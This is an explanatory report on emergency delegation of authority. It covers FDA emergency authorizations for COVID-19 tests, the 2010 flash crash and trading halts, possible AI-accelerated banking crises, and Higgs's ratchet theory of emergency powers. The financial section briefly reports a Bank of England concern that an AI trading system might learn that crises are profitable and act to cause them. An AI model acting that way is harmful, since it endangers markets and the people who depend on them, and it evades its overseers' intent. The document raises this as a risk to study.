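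Under a policy of non-enforcement, the legal requirement remains, but the agency announces that it does not intend to act against companies that fail to meet it. FDA staff examine the evidence for a particular product before granting an EUA and can attach conditions to its use, whereas under non-enforcement it is possible that nobody outside the company examines the evidence.

### Antibody tests sold before review

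An antibody test checks a person's blood for signs of past infection. *The Role of Antibody Testing for SARS-CoV-2* (Theel, Slev and colleagues, 2020) noted that tests for the virus itself needed an emergency use authorization, while makers of antibody tests could choose whether to apply for one. Under the FDA's policy of 16 March 2020, a company could sell an antibody test once it had itself verified the test's accuracy, labeled it as the policy required and notified the agency.

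Shah and Shuren give the agency's reasons in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Doctors were not supposed to diagnose current infections with these tests, so the FDA considered errors less dangerous. Officials also urgently wanted to know how far the virus had spread. The policy was meant to confine the tests to certified laboratories, some of which checked kits before using them. That would have been a useful second safeguard, but some companies advertised their tests for home use or for diagnosis.

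Fierce Biotech reports that 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA within two weeks, and 164 by the end of April. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 175 tests on the market, some from companies that had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". The FDA listed the tests on its website, which confused buyers and made unreviewed products look official. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer claimed that 97% of uninfected people would test negative, but the true figure was close to 20%.

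The FDA was under pressure to move quickly. According to Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020), the policy was widely seen as an overcorrection after the government's earlier failures, which included an unreliable diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged officials to deploy antibody tests rapidly. As late as mid-April, Gibbs, Cato and Schlanger complained in *New FDA Policy Significantly Limits Serological Testing* (2020) that the FDA's limits would worsen the testing shortage.

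Faulty tests were also a problem outside the United States. Most regulators relaxed their requirements, according to *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, and more than 700 COVID-19 tests of all kinds went on sale worldwide within six months. Britain, Spain, Slovakia and Denmark all bought large numbers of faulty tests. Oxford University scientists found that millions of Britain's tests were unusable after the country had bought them, and the same check before the purchase could have saved the money.

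### How a fairly accurate test can be mostly wrong

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Suppose 10,000 people take an antibody test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 1% of them have had the virus, 90 of those 100 people test positive. But so do 5% of the 9,900 people who were never infected, or 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct.

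| Share of people previously infected | True positives | False positives | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows. As in the Patriot example, false positives make up a larger share of all positives when real cases are rare. In the first group, someone who read a positive result as proof of immunity would be wrong about five times in six.

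Shah and Shuren suggest that some people may need a second test. If all 585 people who tested positive in the first row took another test with the same accuracy, about 81 of the infected and 25 of the uninfected would test positive again, so 77% of those who tested positive twice would be infected. This assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests react to antibodies from an ordinary cold, for example, the second test adds much less information.

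Researchers who want to know only how far the virus has spread can correct for errors without knowing which results are wrong:

true share infected = (share testing positive − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first row, 5.85% test positive, and the formula gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. This supports the FDA's argument that an imperfect test could answer questions about a population. But the researchers need to know the test's real false positive rate. If they believed a label listing 97% specificity, they would use 3% instead of 5% and conclude that 3.3% had been infected, more than three times the true share. The March policy relied on companies to measure those rates.

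### The reversal in May

On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA and submit their data, generally within 10 business days. West and colleagues report that the agency required at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, measured on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. Even samples this small can identify poor tests. To reach 95% specificity on 75 negative samples, a test can give at most three false positives, and a test with a true specificity of 90% would meet that limit only about 5% of the time.

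The National Cancer Institute also tested kits independently for the FDA, which withdrew one company's EUA in June as a result. West and colleagues count 240 antibody tests that the agency eventually barred from distribution, though it did not recall those already sold. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* describes a similar group of 225 as having lost their EUAs, but most cannot have had one, because the FDA had authorized only 75 antibody tests by April 2021.

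Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed". They said the agency would not repeat it, according to CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021). Their admission is more convincing because Shuren had defended the policy in May 2020. MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy. West and colleagues warn that false results could have led people to take more risks. This is plausible, but it does not show how many people were harmed.

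The correction was also uneven. In August 2020 HHS announced that laboratories would not need FDA review before using tests they had developed themselves. It withdrew that policy in November 2021, under a new administration.

### Prediction models and medical software

The FDA relaxed its rules for software in both ways. Its April 2020 enforcement policy for imaging systems let makers of cleared scanners and image-processing software make limited changes without the usual advance submission, provided the changes did not create an undue risk. The company initially decided whether a change met that condition.

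In 2020 the FDA also issued EUAs for two other algorithms: CLEWICU, which predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients, and COViage, which makes similar predictions for people hospitalized with COVID-19. In March 2021 it authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that used machine learning to look for signs of infection in a person's pulse. The armband was for screening people without symptoms, not for diagnosis. CLEWICU received normal clearance in 2021, so its emergency authorization replaced the usual review only briefly.

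Researchers meanwhile published hundreds of models that no regulator had examined. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, first published in the BMJ in April 2020. The third update covered 232 models and identified two as promising. By the fourth, the team had screened 126,978 titles and narrowed its focus to models that predict who will become infected or seriously ill. The team assessed 606 developments or tests of such models and rated only 29, about 5%, at low risk of bias. The most common flaws were too few patients and inadequate checks of the models' performance.

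Those flaws make a model look better than it is. Wynants and colleagues measured performance with the C-index. For a model predicting death, this is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, and random guessing would score 0.5. Even in studies at low risk of bias, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for newly developed models, but from 0.56 to 0.78 for existing models tested on new patients.

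In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed programs that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of 2,212 papers, 415 passed a first screening and 62 of those passed a quality check. The reviewers judged none of the models in those 62 papers fit for clinical use. Some researchers had combined public image collections without realizing that they overlapped, so the same image could appear in both training and testing. Others had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children aged one to five. A program could then score well by telling adults from children, but it would fail where all the patients were adults.

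Neither review shows that hospitals relied on these models, and most of the models probably never reached a patient. Hospitals did use the Deterioration Index from Epic, a maker of hospital records software. Epic had built it before the pandemic, so hospitals could apply it to COVID-19 patients without buying anything new. An emergency rule for new products does little to control a new use of software that is already installed. Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the index on 392 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021). It scored 0.79 on a measure equivalent to the C-index, which makes it useful for deciding whom to check first, but relying on it alone to send someone home would be risky.

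QCovid is a model that uses age, weight, existing illnesses and other facts in medical records to estimate a person's risk of dying from COVID-19. In February 2021, England's health service used it to add about 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to stay home for their own protection, and gave roughly 800,000 of them priority for vaccination. Doctors could hardly have searched the records of every adult by hand in time. QCovid was also one of the few models that Wynants and colleagues found to perform adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Its developers had data on millions of people, and independent statisticians had tested it.

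### The cost of waiting

Keeping the normal rules in place can also lead to deaths. The United States confirmed its first known cases in January 2020, but West and colleagues note that public health laboratories were not authorized to use their own tests until the end of February or early March. After the FDA introduced a shorter application form, it authorized 163 diagnostic tests by 31 July.

The COVID-19 vaccines show that evidence can be strong even when the legal standard is weaker. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The FDA had told manufacturers in advance that it expected large trials and about two months of follow-up. It issued the emergency use authorization in December 2020 and gave full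 approval in August 2021. More than 300,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between those dates, so withholding the vaccine until full approval would have led to many more deaths.

The FDA set its requirements for vaccines before it had any applications to decide on, but it set minimum accuracy requirements for antibody tests only after the tests were on sale.

The FDA can also correct a mistaken EUA. On 28 March 2020 it authorized the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, on thin evidence. It revoked the EUA on 15 June after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks, which included serious heart problems. By then a large British trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The FDA could act on such evidence because the EUA rested on stated criteria, which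 the drugs no longer met. FDA's *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of a Medical Device During COVID-19* (2021) records a similar decision about a system for cleaning used respirators, after new information showed that the respirators fitted and filtered less well once cleaned.

These revocations depended on evidence collected after the products were in use. Without the trials, doctors would have seen some patients recover on hydroxychloroquine and had no way to tell whether the drug had helped.

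### The return to normal rules

The public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, but that did not end the EUAs, which depend on the separate HHS declarations. Two months earlier, HHS had amended the finding behind those declarations to also cover a "significant potential" for an emergency.

The FDA published two transition plans in March 2023, one for devices sold under non-enforcement policies and the other for devices with EUAs. Most of the non-enforcement policies, including the one for imaging systems, ended on 7 November 2023, 180 days after the emergency expired. Companies that wanted to keep selling a device under relaxed terms needed to have a normal application under review by then.

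The second group had no deadline until HHS set one. On 29 June 2026 the Secretary found that circumstances no longer justified emergency use. Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) gives the end dates as 26 December 2026 for devices and 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products, and reports that HHS acted because approved COVID-19 treatments had become broadly available. The device EUAs will have outlasted the public health emergency by more than three and a half years. Some of that delay gave companies time to apply for normal approval, but the first approved treatments appeared before 2026.

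According to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), a device can stay on sale past the December date if the agency has accepted a normal application for it but has not yet ruled on it. Patients who began treatment with an unapproved product may also continue it if their doctor finds it necessary. The remaining vaccine EUAs ended earlier, on 27 August 2025. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA approved updated vaccines for people at higher risk, with Pfizer's limited to those aged five and over. Children under five, who could receive Pfizer's vaccine under the EUA, therefore lost access to it.

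EUAs for other diseases have lasted much longer. The FDA authorized a CDC test for the respiratory disease MERS in June 2013 and reissued the authorization in June 2024. This may be reasonable, because few companies would pay for a full application for a test that almost nobody needs, yet the country would want one immediately in an outbreak. But the normal route can work even for a rare disease, as it did in 2019 when the FDA gave regular marketing permission to a rapid Ebola test.

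At least one pandemic waiver became a standing policy. In 2020 the FDA let the makers of cleared patient monitors, such as devices that measure blood oxygen, adapt them for remote use without a new application. In October 2023 it replaced that waiver with a revised policy that did not depend on the emergency and had no end date. Companies can still make certain limited changes to a monitor for home use without prior FDA review.

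## The 2010 flash crash and automated financial markets

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost and regained hundreds of billions of dollars in value within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in several minutes before rebounding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. Computers already did much of the trading, so this "flash crash" was not a case of people delegating authority in an emergency. But one part of the fall ended just after a computer halted trading, and regulators responded to the crash by giving computers more authority to do so.

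### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US commodities and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Worries about Greece's debt had made investors nervous all day, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The report does not name the company, but Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

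The company used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time it took. The program would aim to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 5,400 after a minute in which 60,000 were.

The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and are designed to hold very little. These firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the company's program sold faster, finishing in about 20 minutes. Once in the previous 12 months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell at least as many contracts, because its traders sold some by hand and others with programs that took account of price and time.

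| Eastern time | What happened | What people could see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling | The fund could cancel its order; other traders saw only the sales |
| 2:41–2:45 | Futures fall by more than 5% | Traders saw a steep fall without an obvious cause |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses futures trading for five seconds | Traders could enter, change or cancel most orders |
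| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes and prices start to rise | Traders could see that the fall had stopped |
| 2:46–3:00 | Some shares collapse, then most recover | Firms decided whether to resume trading |

Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, explained the pause to Congress as executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Some traders had left stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One second before the pause, the contract was trading just under 1,070 points. Sales took it down to 1,062, where an order to sell 150 contracts pushed it to 1,058.25. That set off another order for 150 contracts, which took the price to 1,056. The exchange's software stops matching buyers with sellers if stop orders would move the price more than six points. After the five-second pause, trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes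 the price had risen to 1,097.

The pause may not have been the only reason the futures price stopped falling. Duffy said several firms had started buying again at 1,056 before trading stopped, though he gave this account five days after the crash, while defending his exchange. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out why the market was falling, but the pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and let other traders' programs offer to buy. People had more time afterward because the futures price was no longer falling.

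Individual shares kept falling. At many firms, software had paused automatic trading when prices passed preset limits, and staff then had to decide what to do. According to the CFTC and SEC, they had to consider whether their data was correct and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Many firms traded less or stopped trading. This was reasonable for each firm, but it removed buyers while others were still selling. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50.

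The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares under its own rule. Duffy argued that this made some falls worse by sending orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Market-wide halts did not start because at that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow, which had fallen just under 10%.

### The dispute over causes

The fund's order was only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, and the program sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. But it had sold about 35,000 before the pause, and the 16 high-frequency accounts in the market rarely held more than 3,000 between them. They could not have absorbed those sales without changing how they traded. Trading records show that they kept trading as usual, so they neither set out to cause the crash nor acted to stop it.

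In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. On the day of the crash, his program ran for more than two hours, but he switched it off a few minutes before the steepest fall. His orders may have weakened the market, but they cannot explain the final collapse on their own. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the commodities regulator's commissioners, had already concluded that there was "no one culprit".

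Investigators with complete records argued over the causes for years, so traders could not have found them in minutes. The pause in futures trading worked without anyone knowing the causes, because the software that triggered it responded only to the size of the price movement.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the cause of a fault without first stopping the system. A faulty installation on one of its eight servers was sending millions of unintended orders to the market. The securities regulator's 2013 order against Knight describes 97 automated emails, sent before trading opened, that mentioned an error, but staff did not treat them as alerts. Staff had the authority to shut the system down, but no adequate procedure for deciding when to do so. While the system kept trading, they removed the new code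 from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers too. A preset limit on how much the system could buy might have stopped it before anyone understood the fault.

### Cancelled trades and automatic limits

People at the exchanges provided the first remedy for the flash crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those just before the crash. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not. Cancelling trades can undo a mistake, but the risk of cancellation also gives buyers a reason to stay away during a crash. If a trader buys a share for $15 and resells it for $30, the exchange could cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would still owe the share.

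Regulators therefore tried to prevent such trades. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a plan that sets price bands for individual shares. During the main part of the day, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

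Suppose a share has been trading at $40. Buyers want 1,000 shares at $39.90 and 500 at $39. The only other offer to buy is at one cent, which a trading firm has posted as a placeholder because it must always quote a price. Someone then orders the sale of 2,000 shares at any available price. Without a price band, the last 500 sell for a total of $5. With a band whose lower limit is $38, they remain unsold, and a pause in trading gives other buyers time to notice. If one offers $38.50, the seller receives $19,250 for them. But if bad news has reduced the share's value to $20, the pause only delays the fall in price.

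For the whole market, the exchanges adopted automatic halts in 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* notes that they took effect only once before 2020, in October 1997. The current rules, introduced as a trial after the flash crash, compare the S&P 500 with its previous closing value. If it had closed at 4,000, they would work as follows:

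| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3,720 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 3,480 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 3,200 | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

### The halts of March 2020

The first real test of these rules came when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States. The figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and large trading firms prepared at the SEC's request.

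| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening began | Fall at the close, from previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. On all four days, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end, and prices soon became less erratic. But prices often become less erratic after an extreme movement anyway, and the group had no similar day without a halt for comparison. Its members had also designed or worked under the rules they were judging.

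On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This does not mean the halts failed, since investors had good reason to think the pandemic would hurt companies. In 2010, by contrast, most prices recovered almost at once. The software that starts a halt cannot distinguish between these two kinds of fall. A halt gives people time to do so, and 15 minutes is much more useful for this than five seconds.

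The automatic system still depended on people. New York Stock Exchange staff opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each halt and kept it open until trading resumed. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades sent after the halts began.

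Critics of halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell quickly to avoid getting stuck, and their selling triggers it. The best-known evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close together that anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. On 7 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, four trading days after introducing them, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

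The American evidence suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges used detailed trading data to study the March 2020 halts and announced the results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Global Trading, the study found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before a halt and that market conditions generally improved significantly afterward. However, the federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in the result, and the study provides little evidence about a magnet effect on 16 March, when trading stopped after one second. The American and Chinese findings do not necessarily conflict, because the American limits are further apart than China's were.

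After extending the trial several times, the SEC made the American rules permanent in March 2022, as its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) records. Under the permanent rules, exchanges must take part in regular industry tests and, after any halt, send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. Automated systems therefore kept the authority after the crisis, but only following a review, and they may use it only to stop trades.

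### Could AI shorten a banking crisis to minutes?

Trading halts on exchanges cannot stop a bank's lenders from refusing to renew its loans, which is how many financial crises develop. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue that AI will speed up these crises too. After a shock, each institution must choose between staying in the market and running, which means selling assets and withdrawing funds before others do. People may take days to analyze their position and get approval. AI could do this much faster, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Faster selling would also have a larger effect on prices, so a shock that institutions could once have survived might now start a run.

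Central bankers usually prefer to decide during a crisis whom to help and on what terms. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, argue that this may be too slow. They propose facilities with preset rules that would provide support as soon as stress reached a certain level. They also suggest that authorities build their own AI, connect it directly to AI at private firms, and form partnerships with those firms.

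A triggered facility might prevent a run, as in this invented example. A bank owns an asset that will pay $100 next month. If the other banks sell theirs, its lenders will demand their money back, forcing it to sell late for $70. If it sells at once, it will get $80 if the other banks also sell, or $95 if they don't. The facility would lend the bank the money it needs to repay its lenders, at a cost of $2.

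| The bank's choice | If others hold | If others sell |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $95 | $80 |
| Hold, without the facility | $100 | $70 |
| Hold, with the facility | $100 | $98 |

The facility makes holding the better choice for the bank whether or not the others run, whereas without it the bank should do whatever it expects the others to do. If every bank knows this, none of them runs and the central bank may never have to lend. The benefit depends on banks believing that the support will arrive, and they can trust an automatic rule more easily than an official who might decide otherwise.

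The main objection to this certainty is that banks that know when help will come may take more risks, and a trader might try to push prices down to the trigger. The example also assumes that the asset will pay $100. If it will pay only $60, the facility lends to a bank that may never repay, and a falling price does not show which is true. A facility that lent whenever the S&P 500 fell 5% in a few minutes could have lent during the flash crash, even though most prices recovered without it. Central banks can reduce these risks by charging high interest, demanding good collateral and limiting total lending, but each condition makes the promise of help less reassuring.

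A triggered facility also does not require AI. People could write its rules and test them in calm conditions, as they do for market halts. An AI system that judged which banks to rescue would have much wider authority. *AI and financial stability* (Daníelsson, 2025) illustrates the speed of AI with an estimate of the damage from 25% US tariffs on Canada. The Bank of Canada had put the loss at 6% of GDP. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek took 12 seconds to build its own model and estimated 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. That range includes the Bank's figure, but it is so wide that an official would still have to decide how large a shock to prepare for.

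World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* argues that authorities cannot simply wait, because banks that adopt AI gain an advantage, their competitors follow, and supervisors have to accept it. The article describes an "arms race" that the authorities seem likely to lose, and advises them to stop insisting that banks use models whose decisions people can explain. That advice is hard to reconcile with human oversight, because an official who cannot find out why a bank's system is selling will have more difficulty deciding whether to lend to the bank, stop its trades or let it fail.

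A crisis can also move faster without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion the next. People made those decisions, using phones and online banking. This supports the claim that authorities may have only hours to respond, but it weakens the case that they need to prepare mainly for AI.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms using similar AI models might trade in the same way during market stress. It also said that a trading system might learn that crises were profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee presented this as a possible future risk that it had not observed. In a survey published in late 2024 by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as making fully autonomous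 decisions.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked comparable data on how firms used it. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized British regulators for their wait-and-see approach and called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. Such tests could provide the first systematic evidence on the forecast that a crisis could unfold in minutes, if regulators can learn enough about how firms' systems would respond.

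## Whether emergency powers are given back

The American economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that governments keep part of the power they gain in a crisis. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that the US government's authority over the economy grew in the twentieth century largely through a few crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression. People who worry about emergency delegation to AI often assume that the same ratchet effect applies, and that some of that authority would stay with AI after the emergency ended.

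### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divided each episode into five stages. The table roughly matches these stages to federal spending around the Second World War, using the St. Louis Fed's *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product*.

| Stage | Years | Federal spending as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Normality before the crisis | 1940 | 9.2% |
| Expansion | 1941–1943 | 10.6% rising to 38.7% |
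| Maturity | 1944–1945 | 40.7% |
| Retrenchment | 1946–1948 | 24.3% falling to 10.8% |
| Normality after the crisis | 1949 onward | 14.3% in 1949 |

Higgs worried more about government authority over people's lives than about spending. A government gains that authority when it drafts soldiers, whereas hiring more of them at market wages only makes it bigger. Higgs thought governments prefer the draft in a crisis because it hides the cost. Voters would see the cost of hired soldiers in their taxes, but nobody adds up what draftees would have earned elsewhere. Citizens also want the government to act at once and will accept less debate, which leaves officials freer to follow their own preferences.

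Other scholars had argued that retrenchment is incomplete because people who benefit from the new agencies fight to keep them. Higgs accepted this but thought it left too much out, because courts and legislatures had also changed their view of what government may do. His own explanation was that people learn from living under emergency controls. Officials improve the controls and make them less annoying. Critics who predicted tyranny look foolish when elections go ahead as usual, and some people build careers inside the new system. Meanwhile, people largely stop learning how to make the old arrangement work better.

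### The retained share

A simple way to measure a ratchet is to ask how much of the crisis increase remains afterward:

retained share = (after − before) / (peak − before)

If software decided 10% of an agency's cases alone before an emergency, 80% at the peak and 24% a year later, 14 points of the 70-point increase would remain, so the retained share would be 20%. A retained share of 0% means a full return, and 100% means that nothing was given back.

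For US federal spending, the increase from 1940 to the 1944 peak was about 31.5 percentage points of GDP. The retained share depends heavily on the year chosen as "after":

| End date | Spending as share of GDP | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 10.8% | 5% |
| 1950 | 14.2% | 16% |
| 1953 | 19.6% | 33% |

A historian could use the first row to argue that the United States almost completely demobilized, and the last to argue that it kept a third of its wartime expansion. But the country was fighting in Korea in 1953, so the last row also includes spending on that war. The retained share also depends on the starting date. Measured from 1929, when federal spending was only 3.0% of GDP, the share in 1948 is 21% instead of 5%, because the calculation includes the growth of the 1930s.

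The 1948 result is also sensitive to small differences in the data. The Office of Management and Budget's *Total Government Expenditures as Percentages of GDP* puts federal spending that year at 11.6% of GDP. The gap between the two sources is almost half as large as the increase from 1940 to 1948.

None of these figures tests Higgs's thesis directly, because he compared the government's size after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one, which nobody can observe. If spending would have grown to 11% of GDP by 1950 without the war, the retained share for that year falls from 16% to about 11%. His thesis also requires the gap to last indefinitely, so a government that slowly returned to its old path would not fit it.

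### Objections to the ratchet

Several economists have tested the ratchet thesis on spending, with mixed results. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US data from 1800 onward and saw apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he allowed for war-related costs and for how closely each year's spending tends to follow the previous year's, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear. Both occurred near the time of a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century, and Holcombe concluded that the better question was why that rate had risen. Econlib, an online economics library, adds that a ratchet cannot explain why US spending stayed stable for so long before 1929 despite major wars.

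Recessions provide better evidence for a ratchet. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) covers OECD countries, most of them wealthy, from 1975 to 1998. Government spending rose as a share of GDP in recessions and fell only part of the way back when economies grew. They found that this explained only some of the long rise in spending.

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They also argued that if people know emergency powers tend to stay, they should be reluctant to grant them. They thought long-term changes in technology and population were a more plausible reason for the growth of presidential power, and noted that individual rights may have expanded over the same period.

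Higgs proposes that emergency powers can outlast a crisis because people who have lived under them may come to accept them. But changes in belief are hard to measure, and he acknowledges that a crisis might also turn people against government. Testing his theory therefore requires evidence from each case about who defended a power after the emergency and why.

A ratchet is also not necessarily harmful. In *Emergencies and political change*, Posner and Vermeule argue that political upheaval can free a country from stagnation. A government may discover during a crisis that a rule it suspended was useless. One possible example is the FDA's waiver for remote patient monitors, which the agency turned into a standing policy.

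### States of emergency and democratic decline

Formal states of emergency let researchers compare many countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* counts at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments that did so over COVID-19.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but estimated the increase at 59%. Both figures are relative increases, so if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5%.

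*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) explains that the researchers used expert ratings to identify 54 cases of substantial decline and accounted for other factors, such as economic development and inequality. It also reports that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of emergencies unless it is compared with the rate for declines that did not coincide with one.

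The larger problem is showing that emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do it, or a violent crisis may cause both the declaration and the decline. Turkey's president declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and his government used it to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Emergency decrees made this much easier, but a country where a coup had just been attempted was already in danger. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, describing them as a potential symptom of a sick democracy that may also speed up its decline.

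*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively judges that terrorism is more likely to damage democracy through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and populist politics than through emergency powers. The damage may therefore come through permanent agencies and ordinary laws, which a count of declared emergencies would miss. Such a count would also miss cases like India, where the Israel Democracy Institute says numerous presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

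The wording of emergency rules may also affect how governments use them. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when there were more terrorist attacks, but less likely to do so in an election year, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally increased substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks, which could mean that the powers did not work or that governments kept them where the threat was worst.

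In a second study, *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declared emergencies more often where the constitution made this politically easy. Governments with more discretionary emergency power were also more likely to increase repression after an attack. Constitutions are usually older than the attack, so the attack cannot have shaped their wording. But a country's history may have shaped both its constitution and how its government tends to act.

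### France after the November 2015 attacks

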